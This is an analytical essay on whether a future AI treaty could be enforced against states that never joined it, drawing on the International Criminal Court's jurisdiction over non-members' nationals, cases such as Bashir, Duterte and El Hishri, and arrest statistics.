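# Can International AI Rules Be Enforced Against States That Never Joined Them? The Evidence from the International Criminal Court

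## Treaties, consent and states that stay outside

An international agreement to limit dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) would bind only the states that joined it. Suppose a hundred governments promised not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, but one government with enough computing power made no such promise. That government could still build it. It would be a holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement whose members want its rules to apply everywhere. Many treaties, such as those on extradition, still serve their members when a few countries stay out. An AI limit might not, because the harm its members fear would spread beyond the holdout's borders.

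Governments have already tried to apply treaty rules to people from states that refused the treaty, through the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court prosecutes individuals for atrocities, and its judges assert authority over nationals of some states that never joined. Over more than two decades, some governments have arrested its suspects, others have refused to, and powerful governments have retaliated. Oscar Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, urges anyone designing an AI treaty to study the court.

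### The consent rule

Under international law, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not agreed to it. Governments wrote this consent rule into Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified the convention, but the rule is older than the text and governments accept it as general law.

Treaty consent works like an agreement among neighbours. If eleven of the twelve households on a street sign a promise not to burn garden waste, the twelfth breaks no promise by lighting a bonfire, however much smoke drifts over the fence. The eleven cannot change this by adding the words "all residents" to their agreement.

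Articles 35 to 38 cover the ways an outsider can acquire duties or rights under a treaty. A duty arises only if the treaty's parties intend it and the outsider accepts it expressly and in writing (Article 35). Rights arise more easily, since an outsider is presumed to assent to a benefit until it indicates otherwise (Article 36). Article 37 limits one-sided changes to these duties and rights. For instance, changing a duty that an outsider has accepted normally requires the consent of both sides. Article 38 leaves room for a treaty's rule to reach states that never signed by becoming customary law, which can happen if states in general follow the rule because they believe the law requires it.

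### What "enforcing" can mean

People who ask whether AI rules could be enforced against a holdout may have quite different things in mind.

Enforcing rules against a state that never joined them may mean putting the state itself under a legal duty to obey. The consent rule prevents that, apart from the exceptions just described and the special powers of the UN Security Council.

Enforcing rules against a state that never joined a treaty may mean trying its nationals. A state can prosecute foreigners for crimes committed on its territory without their home state's consent, as it does when it tries a tourist for theft. The ICC's claim over nationals of non-members rests on the argument that its members may hand this territorial power to an international court. Acts committed on a non-member's own territory are a harder case, and a government that wanted to build forbidden AI would most likely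 build it at home.

Or they may mean making the outsider worse off. The eleven households need no authority over the twelfth to stop lending it their tools. Similarly, a state may refuse to sell another state AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, unless it has promised to do so in a trade agreement.

In practice, governments tend to treat a case against one of their officials as a case against the state. An arrest warrant for a president is formally a case against one person, but the president's government seldom sees it that way.

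### Non-members, former members and disobedient members

"Outside" is also an imprecise word. Strictly, only a state that never joined is a holdout, and signing does not count as joining. President Bill Clinton signed the ICC's founding treaty in 2000 but declined to send it to the Senate for approval, according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces*, so the United States has never been a member.

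A state that joined the ICC and then left is in a different position from one that never joined. Withdrawal takes effect 12 months after notice, and the court can still prosecute crimes committed before that date, according to WTOP's *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court* (2026). The Philippines' exit, for example, took effect on 17 March 2019. Two and a half years later, ICC judges authorised an investigation into killings there between 1 November 2011 and 16 March 2019, the last day of its membership. Gambia, South Africa and Hungary all gave notice of withdrawal and then took it back.

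These remaining duties concern the period before a state's withdrawal took effect, which suits a criminal court better than it would suit an AI agreement. A state that stockpiled chips during its notice year could start building on the day its membership lapsed without breaking any rule. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device three years later. The drafters of an AI treaty could set a longer notice period, or require departing members to give up equipment they had obtained as members, but those terms would also need enforcing.

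Members can also disobey the ICC. In April 2025 Hungary's government welcomed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to Budapest, although the ICC had issued a warrant for him and Hungary was obliged to arrest him and hand him over to the court in The Hague. Hungary was in the process of leaving the court at the time, but the Coalition for the ICC's *Victims lose out as Hungary withdraws from the ICC Rome Statute* stresses that withdrawal would not have ended this duty until 2 June 2026. Hungary reversed course after its leader, Viktor Orbán, lost power, and the withdrawal did not go through. A non-member that received Netanyahu would ordinarily have broken no promise to the court. Disobedient members still affect whether the court can enforce its rules against states that never joined, because it depends on its members to arrest those states' nationals.

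### The International Criminal Court

A diplomatic conference adopted the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 17 July 1998, and it entered into force on 1 July 2002, after 60 states had ratified it. The court tries individuals, never states or companies, for four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, which concerns leaders who wage illegal war. It may act only where national authorities are unwilling or genuinely unable to prosecute. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, either the state where the crime took place or the state of the accused person's nationality must also have accepted the court, by joining or by a one-off declaration. Côte d'Ivoire made such a declaration in 2003, ten years before it became a member. Neither state's acceptance is needed if the UN Security Council refers a situation to the court, even one in a non-member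 state. The Council has done this twice, for Darfur in Sudan in 2005 and for Libya in 2011.

The court had 125 members in September 2026, including nearly all of the United States' treaty allies in Europe, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. That number may soon fall. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reports that Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad have all announced that they are leaving. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are not members, and the first three hold permanent seats on the Security Council and can veto any referral to the court. The ICC has 18 judges, a prosecutor and a budget of around €195 million a year, but it has no police force and relies on governments to carry out its warrants.

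### AI rules in December 2026

The closest thing to a world treaty on AI is a binding convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it to any country that September. As of late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, the same number the Council of Europe (2026) announced in June. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel have signed, but China, Russia and India have not.

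Signature mainly signals an intention to join, however, and only one signatory, the European Union, had ratified, on 15 May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe states, and enters into force at the start of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not one of the Council's 46 member states, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from them. If the last of the four arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027.

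Even then, the convention would do little about a race to build superintelligence. Its parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how capable a system may become. Each party can choose how to address private companies, which do nearly all the leading work. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

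The EU's own AI Act has stronger enforcement. It places obligations directly on developers, including foreign ones that sell into the EU, and carries fines of €35 million for prohibited systems. Pearce treats it as the closest existing analogue to a treaty on advanced AI. But it is the law of one bloc, and Pearce concedes that enforcement within the EU is often free of the usual limits on enforcing treaties. Outside the EU there are mostly statements of principle, including recommendations from UNESCO and the UN General Assembly, and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 states and the EU signed in 2023. The General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can impose limits on anyone.

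After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. In November, in Shenzhen, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, has proposed a broader agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of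 AI at Center* (2026).

As of December 2026, there is no binding global limit on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The most specific recent proposal for one came from OpenAI. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI laboratories agree among themselves on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their argument for shared rules is the holdout problem applied to firms. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and lost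 ground as a result, and it does not want cautious laboratories left behind.

### The likely holdouts

Which states stayed out would depend on what an agreement demanded. Some might be small states with cheap electricity and an interest in hosting data centres. Pearce describes a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company does its forbidden development in one country and profits from it in another. A government could host this development without any AI industry of its own, though it would have to import nearly all the hardware.

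The United States, home to OpenAI and most of its main rivals, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, much as it signed the Rome Statute and never ratified it. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump rejects the global AI rules Britain is seeking. China has been willing to discuss incidents and military uses, but it has not joined the convention either, which is the only binding text on offer. Under Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), the British plan depends on both countries. If either stayed out, members would be giving up a technology that a rival was free to pursue, and many governments might decline to join on those terms.

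If both powers joined an AI treaty, most of the states outside it would be unable to make their own chips. If one of them stayed out, it could retaliate against the treaty's members. The ICC has dealt with weaker non-members, such as Sudan and Libya, and with powerful ones, such as Russia and the United States.

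## The legal case for trying nationals of non-member states

The ICC's legal basis for trying nationals of non-member states differs from case to case. The UN Security Council referred the situations in Sudan and Libya to the court. Russians can face charges because Ukraine accepted the court's authority over crimes on its territory. American personnel came under scrutiny because Afghanistan, where some of them allegedly tortured detainees, had joined the court in 2003.

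### Routes to the court

Under Article 12(2)(a) of the Rome Statute, the court may try crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. A Russian officer who orders prisoners shot in Ukraine can face charges in The Hague. If the same officer orders Russian prisoners shot inside Russia, the court cannot try the crime unless the Security Council refers it.

Article 12(3) allows a non-member to accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration. Ukraine did this in 2014 and 2015 and became a member only in January 2025, so the court's 2023 warrant for President Vladimir Putin rested on the declarations. A government cannot limit a declaration to particular crimes or to its enemy's conduct, so Ukraine's declarations exposed its own soldiers to prosecution as well as Russia's.

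The remaining route is a Security Council referral under Article 13(b), which requires no consent from the territorial state or the suspect's state. The UN Charter helps reconcile this route with the consent rule, because every UN member promises in it to carry out the Council's decisions. Sudan, for example, never joined the ICC but made this promise when it joined the UN. The route's weakness is political, as Russia and China showed in 2014 when they vetoed an attempt by other governments to refer the war in Syria to the court.

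According to Opinio Juris' *Libya’s Acceptance of the International Criminal Court’s Jurisdiction* (2025), a state's declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction is a precondition for a case but does not start one. Unless a member state or the UN Security Council refers the situation, the prosecutor must ask judges for permission to investigate.

### The delegation argument

The Council has referred only two situations, so most of the court's claims over non-members' nationals depend on territory. The reasoning behind those claims, the delegation argument, has three premises:

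1. A state may try foreigners for crimes they commit on its territory.
2. It may hand that power to an international court.
3. A trial in that court places no duty on the foreigner's own state, so it does not break the consent rule.

By the same reasoning, the eleven households on the street that promised not to burn garden waste could appoint one person to deal with fires in any of their gardens. The twelfth household promised nothing, but it never had a right to light fires in its neighbours' gardens.

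Few people dispute that states have a general power to try foreigners. The forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, interpreted this power broadly in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey could not cite a rule permitting the trial. The court ruled that Turkey did not need one, because no rule prohibited the trial.

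The harder disputes concern states that have signed away part of this power. Afghanistan, for example, agreed to leave the prosecution of American troops to the United States. Michael Newton, an American law professor, argued from such agreements that a state cannot give a court what it no longer has. Defenders of the court answer that these agreements only settle which government will hold a trial, and that the state keeps the underlying power. The Rome Statute gives them some support. Under Article 98(2), the court may not ask a member to surrender someone if the surrender would break such an agreement with the suspect's home state. The article thus restricts surrender but does not limit the court's jurisdiction.

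Other critics argue that even a state that fully holds this power cannot delegate it to an international court. According to Sadat's *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court* (2023), this was the official American position for many years. Sadat recounts that Michael Scharf responded in 2001 with the logic of the *Lotus* case, arguing that the critics had to find a rule prohibiting such a court.

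Defenders can also point to Nuremberg, where four Allied powers tried German leaders without a German government's consent. The judges wrote that the Allies had "done together what any one of them might have done singly", which is close to the delegation argument. But they also relied on Germany's unconditional surrender, which had left the Allies governing the country, so the precedent fits a defeated state better than an undefeated one that rejects the court.

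It is literally true that a trial places no duty on the defendant's home state. A non-member need not hand over suspects, admit investigators or contribute to the budget, and the court can only invite it to help. Critics say this overlooks the effect on the state when the defendant is an official. In a 2001 article that Sadat cites for the American position, Madeline Morris argued that a trial over official policy is in substance a dispute between states, which international courts hear only when the states concerned agree.

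The ICJ applied a similar idea in its *Monetary Gold* judgment of 1954. During the war, German forces had taken gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank, and Italy and Britain both claimed it. Italy's claim depended on showing that Albania had wronged it by nationalising the bank, but Albania had not agreed to take part in the case. The ICJ declined to rule because doing so would have meant judging the conduct of an absent state.

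The usual reply is that the ICC decides only whether a person is guilty. Its verdict imposes no obligation on the defendant's home state, and under Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute a conviction does not affect the responsibility of states. If the *Monetary Gold* rule applied to criminal trials generally, Ukraine's own courts could not try a Russian soldier for following a criminal order, and almost nobody claims that they can't.

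This reply is convincing when the accused is a soldier who shot a prisoner, but less so when the accused is a minister. To convict someone of crimes against humanity, ICC judges must find that the attack on civilians followed the policy of a state or organisation. If the accused is a head of government, that finding is in practice about the state.

### Power from the international community

Some of the court's defenders think the delegation argument concedes too much, because a court that holds only the powers its members delegated inherits every limit on their powers. In a submission to the prosecutor, 9BR Chambers (2019), a group of barristers, contrasted delegation, on which the prosecutor's office had relied, with the theory that the court exercises a right to punish that belongs to the international community as a whole.

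In Sadat's version of that theory, states together "confer" jurisdiction on an international court so that it can do things they cannot do themselves. For example, national courts generally cannot settle a dispute between two sovereign states, so governments created the ICJ and gave it a power that none of them had. On this view, the ICC's powers can exceed those of any single member, and a member's separate agreements do not limit them.

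The analogy is imperfect, though, because the ICJ hears cases only against states that have accepted its authority, while critics of the ICC object to states creating new powers over states that have not. Sadat answers that genocide and war crimes are already offences under international law for everyone, whatever treaties their governments have signed. Sadat confines the theory to crimes of that sort, tried fairly before a genuinely international court.

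*Why the International Criminal Court's Jurisdiction Doctrinally Attaches* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) offers a more sweeping defence. It argues that treaties exist within general international law, which has long allowed states to protect themselves against rulers who attack the common order. The classical jurists Hugo Grotius and Emer de Vattel accepted that sovereigns could punish such rulers by war, so a trial is the milder option. The essay also relies on the maxim that wrongdoers may not profit from their own wrong, and concludes that they may not complain about the court that tries them. This step is weak because it assumes the guilt that the trial is supposed to establish.

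The choice of theory would matter for an AI treaty because building superintelligence is not a crime under international law. Members could use the delegation argument against a foreign developer working on their soil, but they could not use Sadat's theory until the ban became part of general international law.

### Sitting leaders

Delegation is a particularly difficult basis for trying sitting presidents. While they hold office, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from the criminal courts of other countries. In 2002 the ICJ ruled that Belgium had violated the Congolese foreign minister's immunity when a Belgian judge issued a warrant for him in 2000. Ukraine therefore has no power to try Putin while he is president. If the ICC has only the powers that Ukraine delegated to it, it seems unable to try him either.

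The ICJ allowed for some ways to prosecute leaders, including before "certain international criminal courts", as Opinio Juris' *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (2026) explains. The ICJ's examples were the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda and the ICC, which had not yet opened. It did not say whether the ICC could try a leader whose state had never joined.

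The Rome Statute has two provisions on immunity that are in tension. Under Article 27, official capacity exempts no one from criminal responsibility, and immunities do not prevent the court from exercising jurisdiction. Under Article 98(1), the court may not ask a state to surrender a person if complying would force it to violate another state's immunity, unless that other state waives it. Members gave up their leaders' immunity by agreeing to Article 27, but non-members never agreed to it, so a member that receives a non-member's president can argue that Article 98(1) still protects that president.

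Jordan said roughly this about Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president. According to the case note *Prosecutor v. Omar Hassan Ahmad Al-Bashir*, the court's 2009 warrant for him was its first for a sitting head of state. He attended a summit in Jordan in 2017 and left freely, and ICC judges ruled that Jordan had broken its duty to cooperate. On 6 May 2019 the appeals judges upheld that ruling but reversed the decision to report Jordan to the Security Council and the court's members.

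The judges' reasoning applied well beyond Sudan. They held that customary law had never given heads of state immunity before international courts, so Sudan had no immunity to waive and Article 98(1) did not protect Bashir. They also reasoned, more narrowly, that the Security Council's order to cooperate fully with the court put Sudan in much the same position as a member.

Critics would have preferred the judges to rely only on the narrower reason, which does not apply to Putin or Netanyahu because the UN Security Council referred neither situation. The broader reason does apply to them, but it depends on a reading of state practice that many governments and scholars reject. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Immunities and a Special Tribunal for Ukraine* (2023) describes the case law on leaders' immunity as sparse and unsettled. The ICC's own judges largely consider the matter closed, but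 a government deciding whether to arrest a visiting president may not.

### A crime that crosses a border

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Bangladesh is a member of the ICC, but Myanmar has never joined. The prosecutor asked the judges whether the court could treat the expulsion as a crime committed partly in Bangladesh, and in September 2018 they ruled that it could.

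The argument depends on the legal definition of deportation. Deportation is complete only when the victims cross a border, while moving people by force within one country is a different offence, forcible transfer. The border crossing was therefore an element of the crime, and it was completed in Bangladesh. The judges reasoned that a court with territorial jurisdiction needs only part of the crime to occur on territory it covers. Many national courts apply the same rule, so if someone fires a rifle across a border, the country where the bullet lands can prosecute. In 2019 another panel authorised a full investigation.

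The court could not try killings and rapes that began and ended in Myanmar as separate crimes, no matter how many survivors fled the country. The judges required part of the criminal conduct itself to take place in a member state, which is a much stricter test than requiring only that harm spread there. Under this test, someone who trained a forbidden AI model entirely in a non-member state probably could not be tried, even if members later suffered the consequences, unless the treaty defined the offence to include something that happened on members' territory.

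### Whether Palestine could hand over power

The warrants for Netanyahu and Israel's former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, depend on Palestine's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, which it declared in January 2015 before joining the court that year. The question is whether Palestine is a state with territory and criminal jurisdiction that it can delegate to the court.

In February 2021, two of three ICC judges held in *Decision on the ‘Prosecution request pursuant to article 19(3)’* (2021) that Palestine was "the State" for the purposes of Article 12(2)(a) because it had joined the treaty. They did not decide whether it was a state under general international law. They also held that the court's territorial jurisdiction there covered Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. The third judge, Kovacs (2021), dissented on both points.

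The remaining issue was the Oslo Accords, 1990s agreements under which the Palestinian Authority has no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis. The 2021 majority put it off, writing that interested states could raise the matter later (quoted by the Israel Democracy Institute). Israel did so in September 2024, arguing that the Geneva Conventions did not give the Palestinian Authority separate criminal powers to make up for those the Accords had withheld (State of Israel, 2024). According to Just Security, the United States similarly objected that Palestine cannot confer on the Court a power over Israelis that it does not have itself.

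The judges dismissed Israel's challenge as premature in November 2024, on the day they issued the warrants. In April 2025 the appeals judges reversed that decision and sent the question back. It was still pending when Just Security's *Hollowing Out Complementarity* analysed a December 2025 ruling. Legal Theory Blog's *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC* (30 November 2026) summarises a paper in which Denys Keshkentii and Nir Plesser argue that the court has never examined Palestine's statehood on the merits. They add that the government that joined the court in January 2015 did not then control Gaza, which the warrants concern.

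The Oslo Accords will matter little if the judges adopt Sadat's theory, but a strict version of delegation could invalidate the warrants. The judges could also take a middle course and hold that the Accords limit what Palestinian police and courts may do, but not what Palestine may refer to the court. The warrants have been in force for two years, and the court has yet to defend their legal basis in full.

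The court must give way to genuine national investigations, and Israel also argued that the prosecutor should have notified it again after the Gaza war began in October 2023. The appeals judges rejected this argument by three votes to two. In dissent, Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza wrote that the court must observe its deference to national investigations "with particular rigour" where a non-member is involved. The case for strict procedure is strong for non-members because they never chose to accept the court.

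### Libya's prison and a referral from 2011

A July 2026 ruling addressed the route through the Security Council. It concerned Khaled El Hishri, a Libyan accused of torture, murder and other crimes at Mitiga prison in Tripoli between May 2014 and June 2020. The Council referred the situation in Libya to the court in February 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, and in May 2025 Libya's government accepted the court's jurisdiction for the years 2011 to 2027.

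El Hishri's lawyers argued that Libya's declaration was invalid and that the 2011 referral did not cover the case, according to Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026). The ICC's *Decision on confirmation of the charges* (2026) records that the judges rejected the challenge on 15 July and sent El Hishri to trial on all 17 counts the next day. JURIST's *ICC confirms jurisdiction in Libyan war crimes case* reports that the panel was unanimous on the result, although Judge María del Socorro Flores Liera wrote a separate opinion. A majority held that the alleged crimes fell within the referral, which remained valid whatever the effect of Libya's declaration, according to Libya Security Monitor's *ICC rejects challenge and confirms jurisdiction in Al-Hishri case* (2026).

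A Security Council decision about an uprising can therefore support charges over alleged crimes at a prison three to nine years later. The case did not need Libya's consent, though that consent was welcome.

Defendants from non-member states can also object that the Rome Statute was not their law when they acted. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader from Darfur, argued that his prosecution broke the rule against retroactive punishment because Sudan was not a party at the time. The ICC's appeals judges rejected this in 2021. They asked whether someone in his position could have expected to face such charges under the law that then applied, and charges of murder and persecution clearly met that test. This objection would be much stronger from someone charged with training too large an AI model in a country that permitted it.

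### A member that left

Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, is in a different position from Putin or El Hishri because his country joined the court. The Philippines gave notice of withdrawal in March 2018, about five weeks after the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation. Judges authorised the investigation only after the country had left.

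Duterte's lawyers argued that a state must be a member when an investigation begins, citing Article 12(2), which refers to states that "are Parties". The prosecution cited Article 127(2), under which withdrawal does not affect any matter "already under consideration by the Court". In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), issued on 22 April, a majority of the appeals judges sided with the prosecution. They distinguished the existence of jurisdiction, which lasts while a state is a member, from its exercise, which can continue afterwards if the matter was already under consideration, including in a preliminary examination.

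Ochoa, in *A Not So Clean Break*, stresses the majority's concern that a government could otherwise escape by leaving as soon as the prosecutor took an interest. In the earlier case of Burundi, the prosecutor had asked for an investigation before the withdrawal took effect, so the judges had not needed to go this far. But the majority also wanted withdrawal to have some effect, and Ochoa notes that it set a "clear timeline" for the court to act. So a government that leaves before the prosecutor has opened anything may put even its earlier crimes beyond the court's reach, at least without a Security Council referral.

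The judges treated the Philippines as having accepted the withdrawal terms when it joined in 2011. Duterte's case therefore rests on the country's consent, and the ruling does not extend the court's power over states that never joined.

### Aggression and the Special Tribunal for Ukraine

The court's members were much more cautious about the crime of aggression. When they agreed in 2010 on how the court would prosecute leaders for waging illegal war, they included Article 15 *bis*(5), which bars the court from trying aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on its territory. ICC prosecutors can therefore charge Putin with war crimes in Ukraine but not with the invasion itself. Only a Security Council referral could get around this, as The Insider notes, and Russia would veto one. Members considered removing the exemption at a special session in July 2025 but left it in place.

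The delegation argument does not explain this difference. Invasions and the killing of prisoners both take place on the victim's territory, so a state that can delegate jurisdiction over one should be able to delegate jurisdiction over the other. The difference is partly political, since powerful governments did not want the court ruling on their wars. But Morris's objection is also strongest for aggression, because a leader can be guilty of it only if the state has committed an act of aggression, which the judges would have to decide. A government's decision to build forbidden AI would be a similar offence, because it would also be a state policy.

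Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed on 25 June 2025 to create a separate court to fill the gap. The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine draws its authority from Ukraine's power over crimes on its territory, so it too relies on delegation. The Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine* lists 34 of the organisation's member states, along with the EU, Australia and Costa Rica, as having said they intend to take part in the arrangement for running it.

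The founders of the special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine disagreed over immunity. The Baltic states and others thought the tribunal was international enough to disregard it, according to Just Security, while the G7 countries feared setting a precedent for courts that target sitting leaders. Under the compromise, the prosecutor may investigate Russia's president, prime minister and foreign minister and prepare indictments against them, but the case then stops until they leave office. Anton Korynevych, a Ukrainian official, told IWPR that Ukraine had wanted no immunities at all and that some of its partners disagreed. The G7 includes several of the ICC's main supporters, and their caution suggests that the 2019 ruling on Bashir has not persuaded them that any court backed by enough member states may try a sitting president.

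Other Russian leaders have less protection. The tribunal can try military commanders and officials in their absence, and potentially Belarusians and North Koreans too, as a Ukrainian official explained in European Pravda's *Ukrainian President's Office explains how special tribunal on Russian aggression will work* (2025). If the ICC obtains custody of a suspect, the tribunal suspends its proceedings. Trials in absence have a poor reputation, however. Delval (2026), in *The Special Tribunal for Ukraine*, notes that the Special Tribunal for Lebanon held its main trial without the defendants present, and that many people thought the result lacked legitimacy. The Ukraine tribunal's drafters responded by adding stricter safeguards for absent defendants and making such trials the exception.

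## Whether other states make the arrests

The ICC, unlike the new tribunal for Ukraine, cannot try people in their absence. Its judges can go no further than confirming the charges against an absent suspect, which they first did in November 2025 in the case of Joseph Kony, a Ugandan rebel leader who has evaded arrest since 2005. Even with a strong legal claim over a non-member's national, the court cannot begin a trial until a government detains that person and hands them over, a step called surrender.

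### The duty to arrest

Under Part 9 of the Rome Statute, the ICC may send a request for arrest and surrender to any state where a suspect might be, and Articles 86 and 89 oblige member states to carry it out. A national court then checks that the police have the right person and have respected that person's rights, but Article 59 bars it from reviewing whether the ICC should have issued the warrant. A government that foresees a problem with the request must raise it with the ICC and may not decide for itself that the request is invalid.

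Non-members have no such duty, and a Security Council referral does not impose one on all of them. The Council ordered Sudan's government and the other parties to the Darfur conflict to cooperate fully, and it later ordered the Libyan authorities to do the same. It only urged everyone else to help, as the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025) points out. When Sudan's president flew to Egypt, Saudi Arabia or China, his hosts broke no obligation to the court by letting him leave.

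If a member refuses to make an arrest, ICC judges can issue a non-compliance finding, a ruling that the state broke its duty to cooperate. They can then refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties (the members' annual meeting), or to the Security Council if the Council referred the situation to the court. The Rome Statute sets no penalty for failing to arrest a suspect, although a member that falls two years behind on its financial contributions loses its vote in the Assembly.

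Hungary's case shows how gentle the process is. Three days before Netanyahu's visit in April 2025, the Assembly's president wrote to the Hungarian foreign minister, and published the letter once the visit had begun. On 24 July, judges found Hungary non-compliant and referred the finding to the Assembly. In September, a Hungarian representative repeated the government's position to the Bureau, the Assembly's steering committee, which took note of it. The Bureau then drafted a resolution for the December meeting that would have members take note of the judges' finding.

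Other governments have been treated similarly. *The ICC under Attack* (2025), by FIDH, a federation of human rights groups, cites the International Bar Association's count of 16 referrals by 2024, none of which had led to any action. FIDH suggested modest penalties, such as keeping disobedient members out of the Assembly's leadership posts. According to Justice Info's *After the ICC Assembly, the elephants remain in the room*, the members avoided the subject of cooperation at their December 2025 meeting.

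### How many warrants states have carried out

In *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, the court's president, Judge Akane (2026), counted 32 public arrest warrants that no state had carried out. The *International Criminal Court case tracker* listed 77 defendants slightly later, on 12 November 2026. Of these, 33 were at large, 15 had been convicted and 27 no longer faced charges. The remaining two, El Hishri and Duterte, were in custody awaiting trial.

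The table below covers six situations with suspects from non-member states. It counts people, so someone with two warrants appears once.

| Situation | Legal route | Public warrants | In ICC custody | Surrendered by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan (Darfur) | Security Council referral, 2005 | 5 | 1 | Central African Republic, after he gave himself up | Abd-Al-Rahman sentenced to 20 years, appeals pending; Bashir and three others not surrendered |
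| Libya | Security Council referral, 2011 | 14 | 1 | Germany | El Hishri's trial due in May 2027; four suspects dead; one case left to Libya's courts; eight people not surrendered |
| Georgia | Crimes on a member's territory | 3 | 0 | None | All at large |
| Myanmar | Deportation completed in Bangladesh, a member | None known | 0 | None | No known decision on the prosecutor's November 2024 request for a warrant against the army chief, Min Aung Hlaing |
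| Ukraine | Ukraine's declarations of 2014 and 2015 | 6 | 0 | None | Putin and five others at large |
| Palestine | Crimes on a member's territory | 3 | 0 | None | Netanyahu and Gallant at large; Mohammed Deif, a Hamas commander, dead |

Of the 31 people in the table, 30 come from non-members, and the exception is Deif, a Palestinian. Two of the 30, about 7%, reached The Hague. Two Rwandans accused of crimes in the Democratic Republic of Congo belong in the same group, because Congo is a member and Rwanda is not. France arrested one of them, Callixte Mbarushimana, in 2010 and surrendered him, though the judges later refused to confirm the charges. Nobody arrested the other. With both included, three of 32 reached The Hague, or about 9%.

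States have surrendered far more nationals of members than of non-members. About 15 of the 27 members' nationals wanted for atrocities reached The Hague, or 56%. This count treats Côte d'Ivoire as a member because it had accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration. Excluding suspects known to have died before any arrest, the shares are 65% for members and 11% for non-members.

Because these numbers are small, a few more arrests could change the first share a lot. The breakdown also omits two of the tracker's 77 defendants, whose home states are unclear. The three suspects in the Georgia case are officials from South Ossetia, a breakaway region backed by Russia where most people hold Russian passports, so counting them as nationals of a non-member state is a judgement call. None of these adjustments would eliminate the gap.

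Sealed warrants are a more serious difficulty, because they probably make the public success rate higher than the true one. Judges often keep a warrant secret so that the suspect won't hide, and nobody outside the court knows how many sealed warrants there are. The court normally announces a sealed warrant after the police catch the suspect, but an unsuccessful one may stay secret for years.

The gap is also weaker evidence about the effect of membership than it seems, because the suspects differed in whether they held power. The governments of Uganda, Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali asked the court to investigate, largely to prosecute rebels they were fighting and were glad to hand over. The court's suspects from Russia, Israel and Sudan have mostly been leaders of the government or its army. Afghanistan is a member, but the two Taliban leaders for whom judges issued warrants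 in 2025 control the country, and neither is in custody.

### Bashir's travels

The army removed Bashir from power in April 2019, ten years after the court issued its first warrant for him. During that decade he visited at least nine member states, including Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Congo, and none of them arrested him.

South Africa came closest to arresting Bashir. He arrived in Johannesburg in June 2015 for an African Union summit, and a local human rights group went to court to demand his arrest. A judge in Pretoria ordered the government to keep him in the country while the court considered the case. The next day, as the hearing continued, his plane left from a military air base. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal later ruled that the government had acted unlawfully.

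In July 2017 the ICC's judges also found that South Africa had broken its duty, but they did not refer it to the Assembly or the Security Council. South Africa had consulted the court beforehand, and its own courts had already ruled against the government. The judges also noted that earlier referrals over Bashir had achieved nothing. Jordan, which received him that year, was referred, though the appeals judges later cancelled the referral.

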